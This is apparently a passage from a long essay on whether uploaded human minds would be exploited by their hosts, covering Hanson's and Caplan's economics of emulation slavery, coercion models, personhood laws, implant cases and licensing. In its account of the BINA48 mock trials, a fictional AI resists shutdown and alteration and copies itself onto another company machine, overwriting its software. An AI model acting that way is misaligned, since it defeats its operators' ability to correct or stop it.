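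Test copies might even make the refusal more convincing. A host may doubt one person's threat to stop working, but it would doubt the threat much less after 5,000 copies had all refused its offer. Bostrom and Shulman note that a population of copies provides a lot of data for predicting how its members will behave. That data usually helps the host, but here it would show that the threat was real.

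The host needs only one copy to give in. If each copy independently has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, the chance that all 5,000 hold out is 0.999 to the power 5,000, or 0.7 per cent. The host could then pause the rest and make new copies of the one that gave in. For a 99 per cent chance that all 5,000 held out, each copy's chance of giving in would have to be about 2 in a million.

The copies' interests also diverge once they are running. When Bostrom and Shulman describe copies as identically motivated, they mean minds with non-indexical goals, which do not refer to whoever holds them. Two copies that want malaria to disappear, for example, want the same thing. But if each copy wants to survive, their goals differ, because each wants its own survival. A host could exploit this by promising a comfortable life to the first copy that went back to work. A copy might still refuse if it reasoned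 that the others think as it does. If it accepted, they probably would too, and the host would not need to reward any of them.

Bostrom and Shulman also observe that threats of personal punishment may not deter groups whose members would sacrifice themselves for a collective goal. A clan descended from such a person could hold out. But an employer would avoid copying such people if it could recognise them, and testing copies would help it do so. Emma's company gives her copies apparent chances to collude, then alters their minds until they stop taking those chances. Early hosts might lack the skill to edit minds this way.

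The person would also have to adopt a joint policy before the host's earliest snapshot, or the host could restart them from a copy that lacks it. The safest time to do so is before the first scan, when they can still refuse to be scanned and no host can rewind them. Even a perfect policy binds only one person's copies, so it gives no protection if the host can get the same work from someone who has no such policy.

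### Whether docile copies can do complex work

Employers would need people who are both docile and good at the job. If one person in 1,000 is docile enough, one in 1,000 is skilled enough, and the two traits are unrelated, then one person in a million has both. A host with brain scans of 10,000 volunteers would have about a 1 per cent chance of finding one, while a host with five million scans would have a 99.3 per cent chance. A stubborn but skilled person would therefore have more bargaining power in the early years of uploading, when hosts had few people to choose from. Once any host had found a suitable person and was free to sell copies, the other hosts could buy copies instead of searching.

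If docility gets in the way of the work, suitable people would be rarer still. Caplan does not discuss this, and says he is not confident enough about the details of his scenario to describe them. McCluskey expects a company under close human control to be too static to compete with one whose managers had more discretion. This is plausible for research or management, where a worker who never questions an instruction will carry out the bad ones too, but less so for filing tax returns. Hanson's reply to Caplan also depends on the work being complex, because he thinks fear motivates complex work poorly.

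A host could try to make a skilled person docile instead of searching for one who already is. Emma's company gives her a strong aversion to reflecting on her own values, and Bradley and Saad list this among the ways it stunts her. They also suggest that disabling an emulation's pain centre would probably impair its ability to function, and compare the problem with the difficulty of changing a language model in only one narrow area. An edit that made a scientist stop questioning her employer might also make her slower to question a result.

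Long projects create a further problem for the host. If the host resets a worker every morning, the worker stays as docile as the snapshot but forgets the previous day's work. That hardly matters for short tasks, and Emma's company uses short-lived copies that solve part of a problem, report the answer and end. An engineer who needs ten years to master a system, however, has to keep ten years of memories, and could develop grievances and new loyalties in that time. The host could run a test copy through the whole ten years to check whether the engineer would still be docile at the end, which would cost about 146,000 if running costs stayed at 40 a day. But another copy with different colleagues and setbacks might turn out differently.

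## The view that productive work and competition protect the person

A host that relied on an engineer with ten years of memories would lose a great deal if she stopped caring about her work. Robin Hanson replied to Caplan that most emulations would do demanding work of this kind, and that employers would get more of it from people who were close to free. He made this argument in *The Future of Slavery*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, after Caplan told him to read the economic literature on slavery. Hanson quickly reviewed that literature and found no reason to expect that all emulations would be slaves.

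### Four ways to divide control over a worker

Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights. A slave is someone whose three rights all belong to somebody else. Hanson describes four ways owners have used these rights.

Under full control, the owner decides nearly everything the worker does and uses pain, or the threat of it, to force the worker to do work they dislike. Hanson's examples include rowing a galley, digging in a silver mine and picking cotton. Under mixed control, workers decide many details of their work, rarely suffer punishment and keep some income or status. Owners used mixed control more often for domestic slaves, for complex jobs, and for slaves who had a good chance of escape or sabotage.

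A worker under the debt arrangement owes a fixed sum or a share of earnings, but is otherwise mostly free to choose a job and a home. In a ransom, the worker or the worker's friends buy the rights back. They often borrow the money, which leaves the worker in debt to someone better able to supervise and motivate them. A ransom for an uploaded person would also have to cover every copy the host held.

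Temin (2001) argues in *The Labor Supply of the Early Roman Empire* that Roman slaves were part of the general labour market because owners often freed them, which gave them a reason to cooperate. The prospect of freedom might also motivate an uploaded person, but they would have only the host's word that earlier workers had been freed.

Hanson thinks full control works for simple tasks that an owner can easily check, but works badly when the job depends on the worker's judgement, attention, pleasantness or creativity. He argues that a frightened worker has little motivation to offer these.

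Suppose a programmer produces 100 a day when she works willingly and 80 under threat, and that supervising and punishing her costs 5. Running her costs 40, so forcing her to work earns the owner 35. If the owner frees her in exchange for debt payments of 50 a day, the owner earns 50, and she can pay her own running costs and keep 10. The owner does better with debt as long as she will work willingly for less than 25. Hanson uses this kind of reasoning to conclude that "Debt should be good enough."

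He concedes that monitoring workers and preventing their escape will get easier, but he can think of no other trends that favour slavery. He lists several that work against it: stronger states, fewer wars, better credit markets, more automation, more complex jobs and greater vulnerability to sabotage. He expects slavery to keep declining if all these trends continue in the same proportions.

The concession matters more for an uploaded person than for any earlier worker, because a host can record everything the person does and the person cannot leave without the host's help. If perfect monitoring raised the programmer's output under threat to 95 and cut the cost of supervision to 1, full control would earn the owner 54, and debt would be better for the owner only if the programmer accepted less than 6. Caplan's test copies would remove another cost on Hanson's list, the worker's private knowledge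 of the job. Only the possibility of sabotage and any part of the work that fear makes worse would still count in the programmer's favour.

Hanson also looked for evidence that slave owners valued docility, which is central to Caplan's prediction, and found no data on it. Psychologists who describe personality by five broad traits group docility with passivity, which goes mostly with neuroticism, and neurotic people tend to be less productive. But buyers in the American South paid more for a slave whom the seller guaranteed not to run away, so they valued at least one kind of obedience.

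Hanson wrote that slaves were usually a minority even where slavery was common, and put them at about 10 per cent of the population in both the Roman Empire and the US South. A commenter on Overcoming Bias pointed out that slaves made up as much as 57 per cent of the population in South Carolina and at least 25 per cent in Tennessee. Hanson replied that his 10 per cent was for the whole United States. The corrected figure is less reassuring because it averages plantation states with states that had no slavery, and slaves could be the majority where the law allowed slavery and the work suited it.

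Copying would make such a concentration easier. Hanson expects the first emulations to be successful volunteers in a world that forbids slavery, but he does not promise that attitudes will stay the same. He notes that if slavery became legal and an owner enslaved even one productive emulation, its copies could fill a whole slave sector. The sector's size would depend on how many jobs slaves did better than free workers, and Hanson thinks there would be some such jobs.

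### Why copying lowers pay

Even a free emulation might earn very little. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines an uploaded contract lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. The copy would start with nothing and have to borrow money for its hardware, but it could practise law at once and repay the loan from its wages. If she expects the copy to find its life worth living, she may agree. The same reasoning applies to each further copy.

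Suppose hardware, including the loan repayments, costs 40 a day, contract law pays 100, and the lawyer thinks life is worth living on 45. She would keep agreeing to be copied until competition among her copies cut pay to 45. If an equally good lawyer would accept 41, pay would fall to 41, and every lawyer who wanted more would lose their work, including the first lawyer's copies and those who had never agreed to be copied. A few willing people are enough to cause this, as long as there are too many of them to agree to keep pay up.

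*The Age of Em* applies the argument to the whole economy. Caplan's Econlib review quotes Hanson's prediction that wages would fall "to near the full cost of the computer hardware". Hanson assumes that enough emulations are willing to copy themselves to fill new jobs and that they have not organised to avoid competing with one another. Skill would not protect them, because a brilliant emulation is as easy to copy as a mediocre one. Employers would hire more of the kinds of people who earn high wages today, but pay them little more than anyone else.

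In the earlier bargaining examples, the person's work was worth 60 a day more than it cost, and the person could hope for 30 of that. If competition cut the price of the work to 41, just above its cost of 40, the person's half of the surplus would be 0.50. Customers would get most of the benefit through lower prices. Hanson expects total wealth to rise, and argues that people who copy themselves prefer many poorer copies to one richer one, much as parents accept the expense of children. This argument does not apply to someone who uploaded to stay alive and never wanted a copy.

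Lenders would have the same effect. Hanson expects them to look for capable people with the most extreme and pliable values, because somebody content with a hard life on low pay is more likely to repay. After many rounds of copying, such people would make up most of the population, even if no lender tried to change anyone's values.

Some skilled workers might still earn high wages. Hanson notes that training can be expensive, and that a family of copies might limit its numbers to sell its work for well above the cost of running one more copy, as software companies do. A surgeon who was the only source of her skill could stay rich for years this way. But the family would have to control all of its copies, and the host already has one. Hanson warns that pirates who obtained a single copy could torture millions of duplicates into working as slaves.

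### Running slowly

When biological people's wages fall below what they need to live, they starve or depend on charity, and in some societies they have sold themselves into slavery. Hanson points out on Overcoming Bias that an emulation can instead run more slowly and stay free. He expects fewer emulations to fall into slavery because of this option, even where the law allows slavery.

Running more slowly could save a lot of money. If the cost of computing is proportional to speed, someone who costs 40 a day at normal speed costs 4 at a tenth of that speed and 0.04 at a thousandth. At 5 per cent interest a year, it takes savings of 292,000 to pay 40 a day indefinitely but only 292 to pay 0.04. A person who puts aside 30 a day would save 292 within ten days. Storage adds to the amount needed, because a mind takes up the same amount of memory at any speed. If storage cost 1 a day, a person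 running at a thousandth of normal speed would need about 7,600, which would take about 250 days to save.

Running slowly, however, does not make a worker's earnings cover the cost of hardware. A worker who earns 39 for every 40 spent on processors at full speed would earn 3.90 for every 4 spent at a tenth of that speed. The loss on each calendar day is smaller, but the worker still runs out of money after the same amount of experienced time. Running slowly is useful to people with savings, investments or relatives who will pay, and they would need to have these sources of money in place before copying reduced wages to the cost of hardware.

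Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of *The Age of Em*, describes running an emulation slowly as Hanson's version of retirement. At a thousandth of normal speed, a calendar year would feel like less than nine hours. Hanson thinks the age of emulations might last only a year or two before something else replaces it, so a person retired at that speed would experience all of it as less than a day. They would stay free, but could hardly respond if the host raised its prices or the law changed.

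### Whether the owner of the processors takes everything

A commenter on Overcoming Bias agreed with Hanson that owning slaves would make little sense, but on the bleaker grounds that someone who owned processors could rent them to a free, brilliant and driven emulation and take almost all of her earnings. She would pay because otherwise she could not run at all. She would also know that a copy of anyone who earned more could outbid her, and that she would then stop running.

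The threat of not running does not produce this result by itself, because the two sides in the basic bargaining example still split the gain equally. The owner can take nearly everything when another tenant would pay nearly as much. The table shows what happens if the processors cost their owner 40 a day and the person's work sells for 100 before copying affects its price. It leaves out the value the person puts on being alive, which would push the rent up further in the first case.

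| Situation | Work sells for | Rent | Person keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One owner, no other tenant | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| One owner, equally productive tenants waiting | 100 | about 100 | about 0 |
| Competing owners who can build more processors, copying restricted | 100 | about 40 | about 60 |
| Competing owners who can build more processors, copying free | about 40 | about 40 | about 0 |

Competition among hardware owners resolves only part of the objection. An owner who asked for 90 would lose the tenant to one who asked for 50, and so on down to about 40. This happens only if the person can move, the owners do not collude, and they can build more processors when rents are high. If chips or electricity are scarce, the rent will rise to what the highest bidder can pay, even with a hundred owners. Competition among owners also does not stop copies from bidding down the price of the work.

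Owners might also work together to make the alternatives worse. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages*, by Dippel, Greif and Trefler, studies 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from emancipation in 1838 until 1913. In its model, plantation owners lobby the government to evict and jail squatting farmers, because workers who cannot farm for themselves will accept lower plantation wages. Large hosts would have a similar motive to lobby against cheap, slow hosting for people who did not want to work.

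Another comment on the same post is somewhat reassuring. If emulations earn only 0.1 per cent more than it costs to run them, a slave owner can take almost nothing, and supervision that costs 0.1 per cent of running costs would use it all up. Even a slight customer preference for the products of free labour would then make slavery unprofitable.

But thin margins favour whichever arrangement is more productive, and that could be slavery if coercion makes people produce more. On running costs of 40 a day, the 0.1 per cent surplus is 0.04. If threats raised output by 1 per cent, they would bring in another 0.40 a day, ten times the surplus. The commenter adds that an owner could train one emulation under harsh punishment and then copy it, which would spread the cost of the punishment over all the copies.

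### What coercion did to human workers

Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer and a worker who has no wealth. The employer decides how much to spend on "guns", their term for means of coercion such as guards, confiscated documents and friendly courts. At the same time, it offers a contract that sets a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails. A worker who refuses gets the value of their outside option, minus the harm the employer can do before they escape. A worker who accepts chooses how hard to work, and more effort makes success more likely.

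The employer has to offer only as much as the worker would get by refusing. Each extra unit of threatened harm therefore lets it cut the wage for success by one unit. If the worker succeeds half the time, a cut of 10 saves the employer 5 on average, and if the worker succeeds nine times in ten, it saves 9. The employer keeps adding to its means of coercion until

cost of the last unit of coercion = probability that the work succeeds.

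An employer that wants more effort therefore coerces more. In this model, coercion raises effort, which fits some historians' finding that slaves in the American South were highly productive. Coercion also harms the workers more than it benefits the employer.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky's results suggest that being productive is poor protection. An employer coerces more when the output is worth more, so a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer. A better outside option gives the worker somewhere better to go and also leads the employer to spend less on coercion, so the worker gains more than the improvement in the option itself.

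The outside option depends on what other employers do. Suppose a job with a free employer is worth 60 and coercive employers each threaten harm worth 5. If half of those who escape end up with another coercive employer, escaping is worth 55 in the model. If nine in ten do, it is worth only 15, because most of them have to escape repeatedly.

These results assume that employers do not compete to attract workers. Acemoglu and Wolitzky defend it for serfs tied to the land and for captured slaves. The assumption also fits an uploaded person whose data only one host holds. The model fits less well if other hosts can make offers the person is able to accept.

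Part of the model supports Hanson. Workers who expect coercion have little reason to learn skills that are useful only to their present employer, since becoming more valuable to it brings more coercion. They also have a reason to sabotage its equipment. Both would harm a host that needs its workers to spend years learning its systems. But many uploaded people would arrive already skilled, and the host could copy their skills as often as it liked. It could also treat a person well while they learned a new job, then start coercing them.

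Fenoaltea's *Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (1984) explains why the type of work matters. It compares pain and supervision with ordinary rewards in jobs that mainly need effort and in jobs that mainly need care. Pain can make somebody dig faster, but it is a poor way to make them careful. The model accounts for how owners managed and freed slaves in mines, industry, farming and services, in antiquity and in the Americas. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note Fenoaltea's finding that some galleys used free crews because the better arrangement of oars needed skilled rowers.

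Fenoaltea was explaining patterns that historians already knew, so his theory's fit with them supports it less than a successful prediction would. Still, his claim that fear makes people careless should apply to emulations better than most lessons from the history of slavery. A host can prevent escape and make supervision cheap, but an emulated brain would react to fear much as the original did. If the claim is true of people, it would also be true of emulations, unless the host knew how to edit that reaction out.

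The evidence on pay is better. In Britain, it was a crime until 1875 for a worker to break an employment contract. *Coercive contract enforcement* (Naidu and Yuchtman, 2013) uses changes in the prices of goods to show that prosecutions rose when demand increased in the textile, iron and coal industries and employers needed labour more. After the criminal penalties ended, wages rose more in the counties where there had been more prosecutions.

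*Robustness Report on “Coercive Contract Enforcement”* (Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues, 2024) reproduced all the study's regression tables. This confirms the calculations, but counties with many prosecutions may have differed from the rest in other ways that affected wages. The rise in prosecutions fits Acemoglu and Wolitzky's prediction that employers coerce more when work is worth more. The workers were not slaves, and many had industrial skills. Their value to their employers did not protect them from prosecution, and the wage changes suggest that the law had held down their pay.

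Debt has also been harsher in practice than Hanson describes. *Coercion, Culture, and Debt Contracts*, by Alston, Mattiace and Nonnenmacher, covers the Mexican state of Yucatán during a boom in henequen, a plant fibre, in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries. Workers' debts grew as estate owners used loans both to attract them and to bind them to the estate. Hanson himself writes that about 0.3 per cent of the world's population is in slavery today, mostly in debt bondage. His debt arrangement protects people only if they can choose where to work while they repay. An uploaded person who owed money to the owner of the processors might not have that choice.

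### Working conditions, income and survival

Hanson's argument is most convincing about working conditions. Comfort costs little in a virtual office, and he expects emulations in virtual reality never to feel hunger, disease or intense pain, according to *Reason*. If careful work needs a calm worker, a host that wants to make money has an incentive to provide these comforts. The incentive is weaker for routine tasks and for copies that end after an hour.

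A commenter on Overcoming Bias doubted that even the right to control one's own pain would protect emulations. The commenter argued that if the threat of pain makes people more productive, competition will favour emulations who arrange it for themselves, perhaps by hiring a service to watch them and punish them for slacking. Hanson replied that ten thousand years of farming had already put people under strong selection, with slavery possible throughout, and that most wild animals are not constantly in pain. Neither had data on whether such threats help with complex work, so that question remains open.

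Cruelty may also have little to do with output. In Overcoming Bias' *Power Corrupts, Slavery Edition*, Hanson describes a collection of advice that American slave owners wrote for one another in the nineteenth century. The book gave him the impression that most threats enforced rules about matters other than work, such as when to sleep, whom to marry, how to wash and whether to visit a neighbouring plantation. He had assumed that owners used pain mostly to get more work out of people. Many owners also let overseers do as they liked, though overseers had little stake in the farm's profits and could beat or rape the people under them.

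Hanson concludes that if close control of people's lives is inefficient, a more competitive economy will have less of it, and if it is efficient, more. For an uploaded person, this means that competition discourages only the abuse that costs the host money. A host with a secure market could impose petty rules even if they reduced its profits, and if a technician tormented one copy out of thousands, the loss might be too small to show up in the accounts.

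Good working conditions can come with very low pay. A host can offer its lawyers a pleasant office and real independence while paying them 41 a day, if equally good copies would accept that wage. Someone who is hard to replace can ask for more, but only as long as nobody can copy them without their agreement.

Survival is even less secure. Hanson expects minds to become less flexible with experience, until they can no longer learn new skills or earn enough to keep running. An emulation without savings would then face erasure, by choice or otherwise. He compares deleting a copy made a few hours earlier to deleting a common piece of software, and thinks people would usually see it as a rather small loss. The comparison does not fit a person whose last snapshot is decades old, because deletion would erase all of those years. The host might lose very little, because it could give the job to a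 copy started from a younger snapshot of the same person.

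## The view that law must protect the uploaded person

If deleting an uploaded person were a crime, a host would face the same penalty however little that person's work was worth to it. Sandberg proposes legal rights of this kind, as do Bostrom and Shulman. These rights would cover people who are slow, old or easy to replace as well as those whose work is valuable.

### The proposed rights

In a passage that Chomanski quotes, Sandberg says emulated people need strict privacy, together with legal protection or ownership of the hardware they run on, because the hardware is in a sense their physical body. He adds that encryption or tamper-resistant machines might help.

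BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes Sandberg's view that if ethics forbids us to pull the plug on a biological person, it forbids us to do the same to that person's emulation. He recognizes that this could be expensive, because sick emulations might need a lot of computing and have no realistic chance of a cure. If each cost 40 a day, 10,000 of them would cost 146 million a year.

A law based on this comparison would have to define what counts as pulling the plug. Switching off a life-support machine kills a biological patient, but a host can stop an emulation, keep the snapshot and truthfully say that nobody has died. The host could also run the person at a millionth of normal speed, so that a year felt like half a minute. The law would need to set a minimum speed and limit how long a host may pause someone without their consent.

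Besides their rule that nobody capable of informed consent should work without it, Bostrom and Shulman propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of and however they came to exist. Including how a being came to exist matters for copies, because a host might otherwise claim that a copy made yesterday has fewer rights than the original. Equal status need not mean identical treatment. Bostrom and Shulman would allow special rules on reproduction for minds that are easy to copy, and would limit the political power of illegal copies so that nobody gains by making them.

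They also argue that pirating a digital mind can amount to kidnapping and human trafficking. They suggest an equivalent of child protection services, with power to monitor privately owned machines, because someone could imprison, torture or murder a person inside a computer without anyone outside noticing.

Some of these rights would raise the person's pay. In the earlier example, a fast worker earned 15 more for a job when the host could not test copies to find out how long it took, so a privacy law that prevented such tests would be worth 15 to that worker. A ban on unauthorised copying could be worth more. A host with a willing copy could earn 58 a day during a dispute, which cut the original's share from 30 to 1. Now suppose that using the copy carries an expected penalty of E a day, meaning the fine multiplied by the chance that inspectors catch the host that day. The host's disagreement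 payoff falls to 58 − E, and

person's payoff = 30 − (58 − E) / 2 = 1 + E / 2.

If the host's daily chance of getting caught is 1 in 1,000 and the fine is 20,000, then E is 20 and the person gets 11. A fine of 58,000 would restore the full 30, because the host would no longer gain anything by using the copy. So even weak enforcement helps, but if the host is sure that nobody can look inside its machines, E is zero whatever the fine.

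### One person under present law

Suppose Ruth, an engineer with a terminal illness, pays a company to scan her brain, which destroys it, and to run an emulation of it. The proposed rights do not exist yet, so she has to rely on ordinary law.

Ruth's legal difficulties begin before the scan. If technicians freeze her brain while she is alive, a prosecutor could charge them with killing her or assisting her suicide. Thomas Donaldson, a mathematician with a brain tumour, asked the California courts to let him be frozen before the tumour destroyed his brain, and an appeal court refused in 1992. Ruth might have to wait until a doctor declared her dead, and accept any damage to her brain in the meantime.

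After a destructive scan, Ruth would almost certainly be legally dead, because American states generally treat the irreversible loss of all brain function as death. Her marriage would end, and her executor would pay her debts and distribute what remained. IEET's *The Right to be Uploaded* lists inheritance first among the legal consequences of treating an upload as the same person as the original. If the law did so, Ruth would still own her house. Under current law, her children would inherit it, and her upload would have no claim to it, even though it remembers buying the house.

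The host probably owns or licenses the emulator software, and the contract Ruth signed may also give it her scan. Gizmodo's report of Sandberg's talk lists the ownership of brain scans among the unsettled issues. If the contract does not mention the scan, the files might belong to her estate, and her children could inherit an emulation of their mother and sell it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation probably would not help her either, because it does not apply to the data of dead people.

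Ruth's hosting contract might survive her death, since an executor can usually enforce a dead person's contracts. But the executor has to act for the heirs. If the host owes a refund for unused years, the heirs would be richer if the host switched her off. A trust might be a safer way to pay for hosting, but Ruth would have to set it up before the scan, and somebody else would have to enforce it.

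A nondestructive scan would leave the biological Ruth alive, with her property and her marriage. Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* reports that Sandberg raised questions about contracts, marriage and liability when a person is copied. Under present law, the biological Ruth keeps everything and the uploaded Ruth gets nothing. The uploaded Ruth might still be safer than after a destructive scan, because the biological Ruth would be a living customer who could sue the host for breach of contract, and she would understand better than anyone what the uploaded Ruth wanted. This protection would last only as long as the biological Ruth lived and the two stayed on good terms.

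### Laws that deny personhood to AI

Sandberg expected legal personhood to follow eventually if emulations behaved enough like humans. Several American states, however, have since passed laws that deny personhood to AI. A 2022 Idaho law also denies it to environmental elements, nonhuman animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded a similar list from its definition of a person in 2023. In 2024, Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising legal personhood for a longer list that includes AI, land, bodies of water, plants and the weather. None of these lists mentions a human mind that continues as software.

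Whether they cover Ruth depends first on the words "artificial intelligence". Her lawyer could argue that nobody designed her intelligence, since it came from a human brain along with her memories. The host's lawyer could quote Sandberg's abstract, which describes brain emulation as an attempt to achieve "software intelligence", and Chomanski, who introduces it as a possible route to artificial intelligence. If Ruth won that argument, the host could still say that the computers are inanimate objects and that she is only a state of those computers.

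Utah's list ends with a catch-all for any other member of a "taxonomic domain" that is not a human being. This clause should not cover Ruth, because domains are the broadest groups in biological classification and software does not belong to any of them. But she would still have to persuade a court that she is a human being or some other kind of legal person.

Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in 2025, would leave Ruth less room to argue that the law doesn't cover her. Its definition of AI includes any software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions. The bill would declare such systems nonsentient and bar them from owning property or marrying. Ruth could reply that she is an emulation, not a simulation, but a judge might well think the legislature did not intend that distinction.

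State laws cannot override the federal Constitution. The Thirteenth Amendment abolishes slavery without using the word "person", but in 2012 a federal court in California dismissed a suit on behalf of five SeaWorld orcas, holding that the amendment protects only persons. Ruth would have a better argument than the one made for the orcas, since she remembers being a person whom the amendment protected.

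A legislature could also protect Ruth without making her a legal person. Cruelty laws punish people who hurt animals even though animals are property, and a state could likewise make it a crime to torture or delete an emulation. Ruth would then have some protection from violence but still could not own anything, sign a contract or sue. Her protection would also depend on how the legislature drafted the law. Chomanski notes that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes farm animals and the rats and mice that laboratories use most. A law on emulations might similarly exempt those that do commercial work.

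### The mock trial of BINA48

Lawyers held a mock trial of a case like Ruth's at a meeting of the International Bar Association in San Francisco in September 2003. It concerned BINA48, a fictional computer that handled customer-service calls for its owner, the Exabit Corporation. In the story, as told in *Plaintiff's Brief* (Rothblatt, 2006), BINA48 learns that Exabit plans to disconnect it and alter it so that it loses its personality. It emails several lawyers and offers to pay them from the $10,000 it has saved by moonlighting as an online researcher.

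BINA48's side argued that disconnection would be battery, intentional infliction of emotional distress or cruelty to animals. It asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop Exabit from acting until a court had decided the case. In the petition, it claimed that the harm was imminent, that money could not make up for lost awareness, and that a delay would do Exabit little harm because BINA48 was still doing its job.

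A jury drawn from the audience sided overwhelmingly with BINA48, according to Benjamin Soskis in the magazine *Legal Affairs*. Joseph McMenamin, the lawyer who played the judge, set the verdict aside, ruling that BINA48 lacked standing, the right to bring a lawsuit. Natale (2007) quotes him as saying that the legislature had not created standing for such a plaintiff and that he doubted a court could do so by itself. He therefore refused the injunction but suspended his order until a higher court could hear an appeal, so BINA48 kept running.

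The jury's vote is weak evidence of what real jurors would do, since nobody in the room stood to lose a valuable machine. The judge's reasoning matters more for Ruth. Courts decide standing before the facts of a case, so a court that followed his reasoning would never hear the evidence that she is conscious or that her host has mistreated her.

His temporary order would still greatly help someone in a pay dispute. Suppose a court orders a host to keep a person running at normal speed, at the host's expense, while they argue over pay, and the person stops working. The host loses 40 a day, so its disagreement payoff is −40 and the person's share rises from 30 to 50. If the host can also use a willing copy during the dispute, it earns 58 and spends 40, and the person's share is 21. BINA48's offer to keep working makes an injunction easier to get but gives up the bargaining advantage of stopping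 work. A host that receives 60 a day of unpaid work during the dispute has no reason to settle, and the person's share under the formula is zero.

Rothblatt continued the story for a second mock trial in Florida in December 2005. BINA48 has lost its appeals in California and overhears Exabit's plans on internet calls. It transfers itself to an identical Exabit computer in Florida, overwriting the standby software, and raises its savings to $88,000 for legal fees. Its lawyer asks a federal court to protect it under the Thirteenth and Fourteenth Amendments, and treats the transfer as a move between states. The move gives BINA48 a new court but leaves it on an Exabit machine, and a careful host would not let its software copy itself across the country.

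A legislature that wanted to create standing would need to say who qualifies. Hubbard (2011), in *Do Androids Dream?*, proposes a test for a human artefact that asks to be treated as a person instead of property. It would have to be able to interact with its surroundings and to think and communicate in complex ways. It would also need to have a sense of self, care about achieving its plan for its life, and be able to live in a community with others on the basis of at least mutual self-interest.

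An uploaded adult should pass the test easily if the emulation works, but the host controls some of the traits that the test measures. A copy that will run for an hour has little use for a life plan, and a host that could edit Ruth precisely might remove her concern for the future before a judge assessed her. Legislators could avoid this problem by giving uploaded people their status at the moment of the scan, on the grounds that the biological person already had it. Hosts would then gain no legal advantage by making someone seem less like a person.

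### Owning the hardware

IEET compares an uploaded person's hardware to a prosthetic and argues that if the law treats an artificial arm as part of the body, it should treat an artificial brain the same way. This supports Sandberg's proposal that uploaded people should own the machines they run on. People with electronic implants already depend on hardware that a company made, and for some of them that company has left the business.

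The Argus II gives some blind people a crude form of vision. A camera on a pair of glasses sends images to a wearable processor, which passes signals to electrodes on the retina. Its maker, Second Sight, stopped producing it in 2019 and nearly went out of business in 2020. Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris reported in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2022 that more than 350 people had received the company's implants and could no longer count on repairs or upgrades. Users kept their implants, but the devices still failed, and one user whose processor broke had to look for a spare without Second Sight's help.

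In 2010 Rita Leggett, who had severe epilepsy, joined an Australian trial of an implant from the company NeuroVista that monitored her brain and warned her when a seizure was likely. She came to regard it as part of herself. When NeuroVista ran out of money, the trial's participants had to have their devices taken out. Leggett and her husband tried to buy hers but couldn't, and surgeons removed it. Frederic Gilbert, Marcello Ienca and Mark Cook discussed her case in a 2023 paper in *Brain Stimulation* and asked whether such a removal raises human rights issues.

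Owning the device would have given Leggett a reason that a court could recognise for refusing the operation, but it would not have kept NeuroVista's engineers at work. A device that nobody maintains may become useless or unsafe, as Argus II users found. Similarly, if an uploaded person owned processors, the host could not lawfully repossess or wipe them, but the person would still need electricity, cooling, spare parts, a network connection and a licence for the emulator software. To keep ownership useful after a host's bankruptcy, the law could require hosts to deposit the software and repair manuals with a third party, who would release them if the host closed.

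Another problem is the cost of the machines. If a person needs 20,000 GPUs, as Schons estimates, and each costs $1,000, the hardware alone comes to $20 million. Most people would have to borrow the money, and lenders normally take the equipment as security. If the law treated the processors as a body, lenders could not seize them, so few would offer a loan. The other half of Sandberg's proposal, legal protection for hardware that somebody else owns, avoids this problem. It would work like the rules that stop a landlord from evicting a tenant without a court order. Hosts would probably charge more to cover uploaded people who could not pay.

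Data centres also move programs between machines to balance the load, so a person might run on different processors over time. The law would then have to protect a right to some amount of computing, since no one machine would be the person's body for long. Even if Ruth owned every processor she runs on, someone could still start a stolen snapshot of her on other machines, so Sandberg's proposal needs strict privacy as well as ownership.

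### Licences and bans

Some philosophers think the law should step in before anybody creates a conscious emulation. Chomanski summarises arguments from Thomas Metzinger, John Basl and Sander Beckers that apply to any attempt to build a conscious artificial mind. Engineers make mistakes, and they may be unable to tell when a system becomes conscious or what its experience is like. They could therefore cause suffering on an enormous scale without knowing it. Metzinger concludes that governments should ban research on artificial consciousness. Basl prefers milder measures, and points out that nobody oversees this research on behalf of its subjects as review boards do for research on people.

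The argument is strongest for the failed attempts that would probably come first, and weaker for a successful emulation of a human adult, who could say that something hurt. In Bradley and Saad's story, Emma's mind resembles dreaming or psychosis before she can do any useful work. At that stage she plausibly has emotions and fragments of conscious thought, but she could not have filed a complaint. Bradley and Saad recommend delaying such systems until developers have resolved the ethical problems, which they do not claim is impossible.

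Chomanski thinks a ban on emulations would lose whatever good they could do and might encourage a black market run by unscrupulous people. He imagines a genie who offers to turn a frozen embryo into a child with good prospects for a man named Balthasar. The genie will also hide a device in the child that lets Balthasar alter the child's mind or kill the child. Balthasar could accept if everybody could be relied on to act justly, but he should refuse if everybody were selfish and cruel. Real people fall in between, so Chomanski concludes that whether it is right to create someone so vulnerable depends on how well institutions restrain those with power over that person.

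A ban would protect people who do not exist yet, but it could make things worse for somebody already running. An illegal host would have a strong reason to hide its uploaded people from inspectors. Those people might be afraid to ask for help if the police would seize the computers and switch them off. A ban would therefore have to include a promise that anybody the authorities found would be kept running, and money to pay for it.

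Licensing is less drastic. The state would vet anyone who wanted to create emulations, as the philosopher Hugh LaFollette proposed for parents in 1980, then monitor licence holders and punish abuse. A licence that limited copying would also stop willing copies from driving down wages, so employers would have a reason to lobby for generous limits.

### Whether the enforcers can be trusted

Chomanski expects such lobbying to succeed. He cites Christopher Freiman's argument that political pressure would distort parental licensing even if the written standards were good, and thinks it would also distort licences to create emulations, especially if they brought money or prestige. His wider objection is that inspectors and officials are as self-interested as hosts. He asks why, if they could be trusted to put uploaded people first, we shouldn't assume the same of the people who create uploads.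 He also raises this objection to Sandberg's proposal, because somebody has to enforce privacy and ownership.

He supports the objection with the record of existing institutions. Several studies found that mandatory reporting of suspected abuse and investigations by child protection services had no effect on children's wellbeing, and there are anecdotes of officials abusing their powers. Some critics think ethics boards protect research subjects poorly, while other researchers say nobody has workable criteria for measuring how well the boards do.

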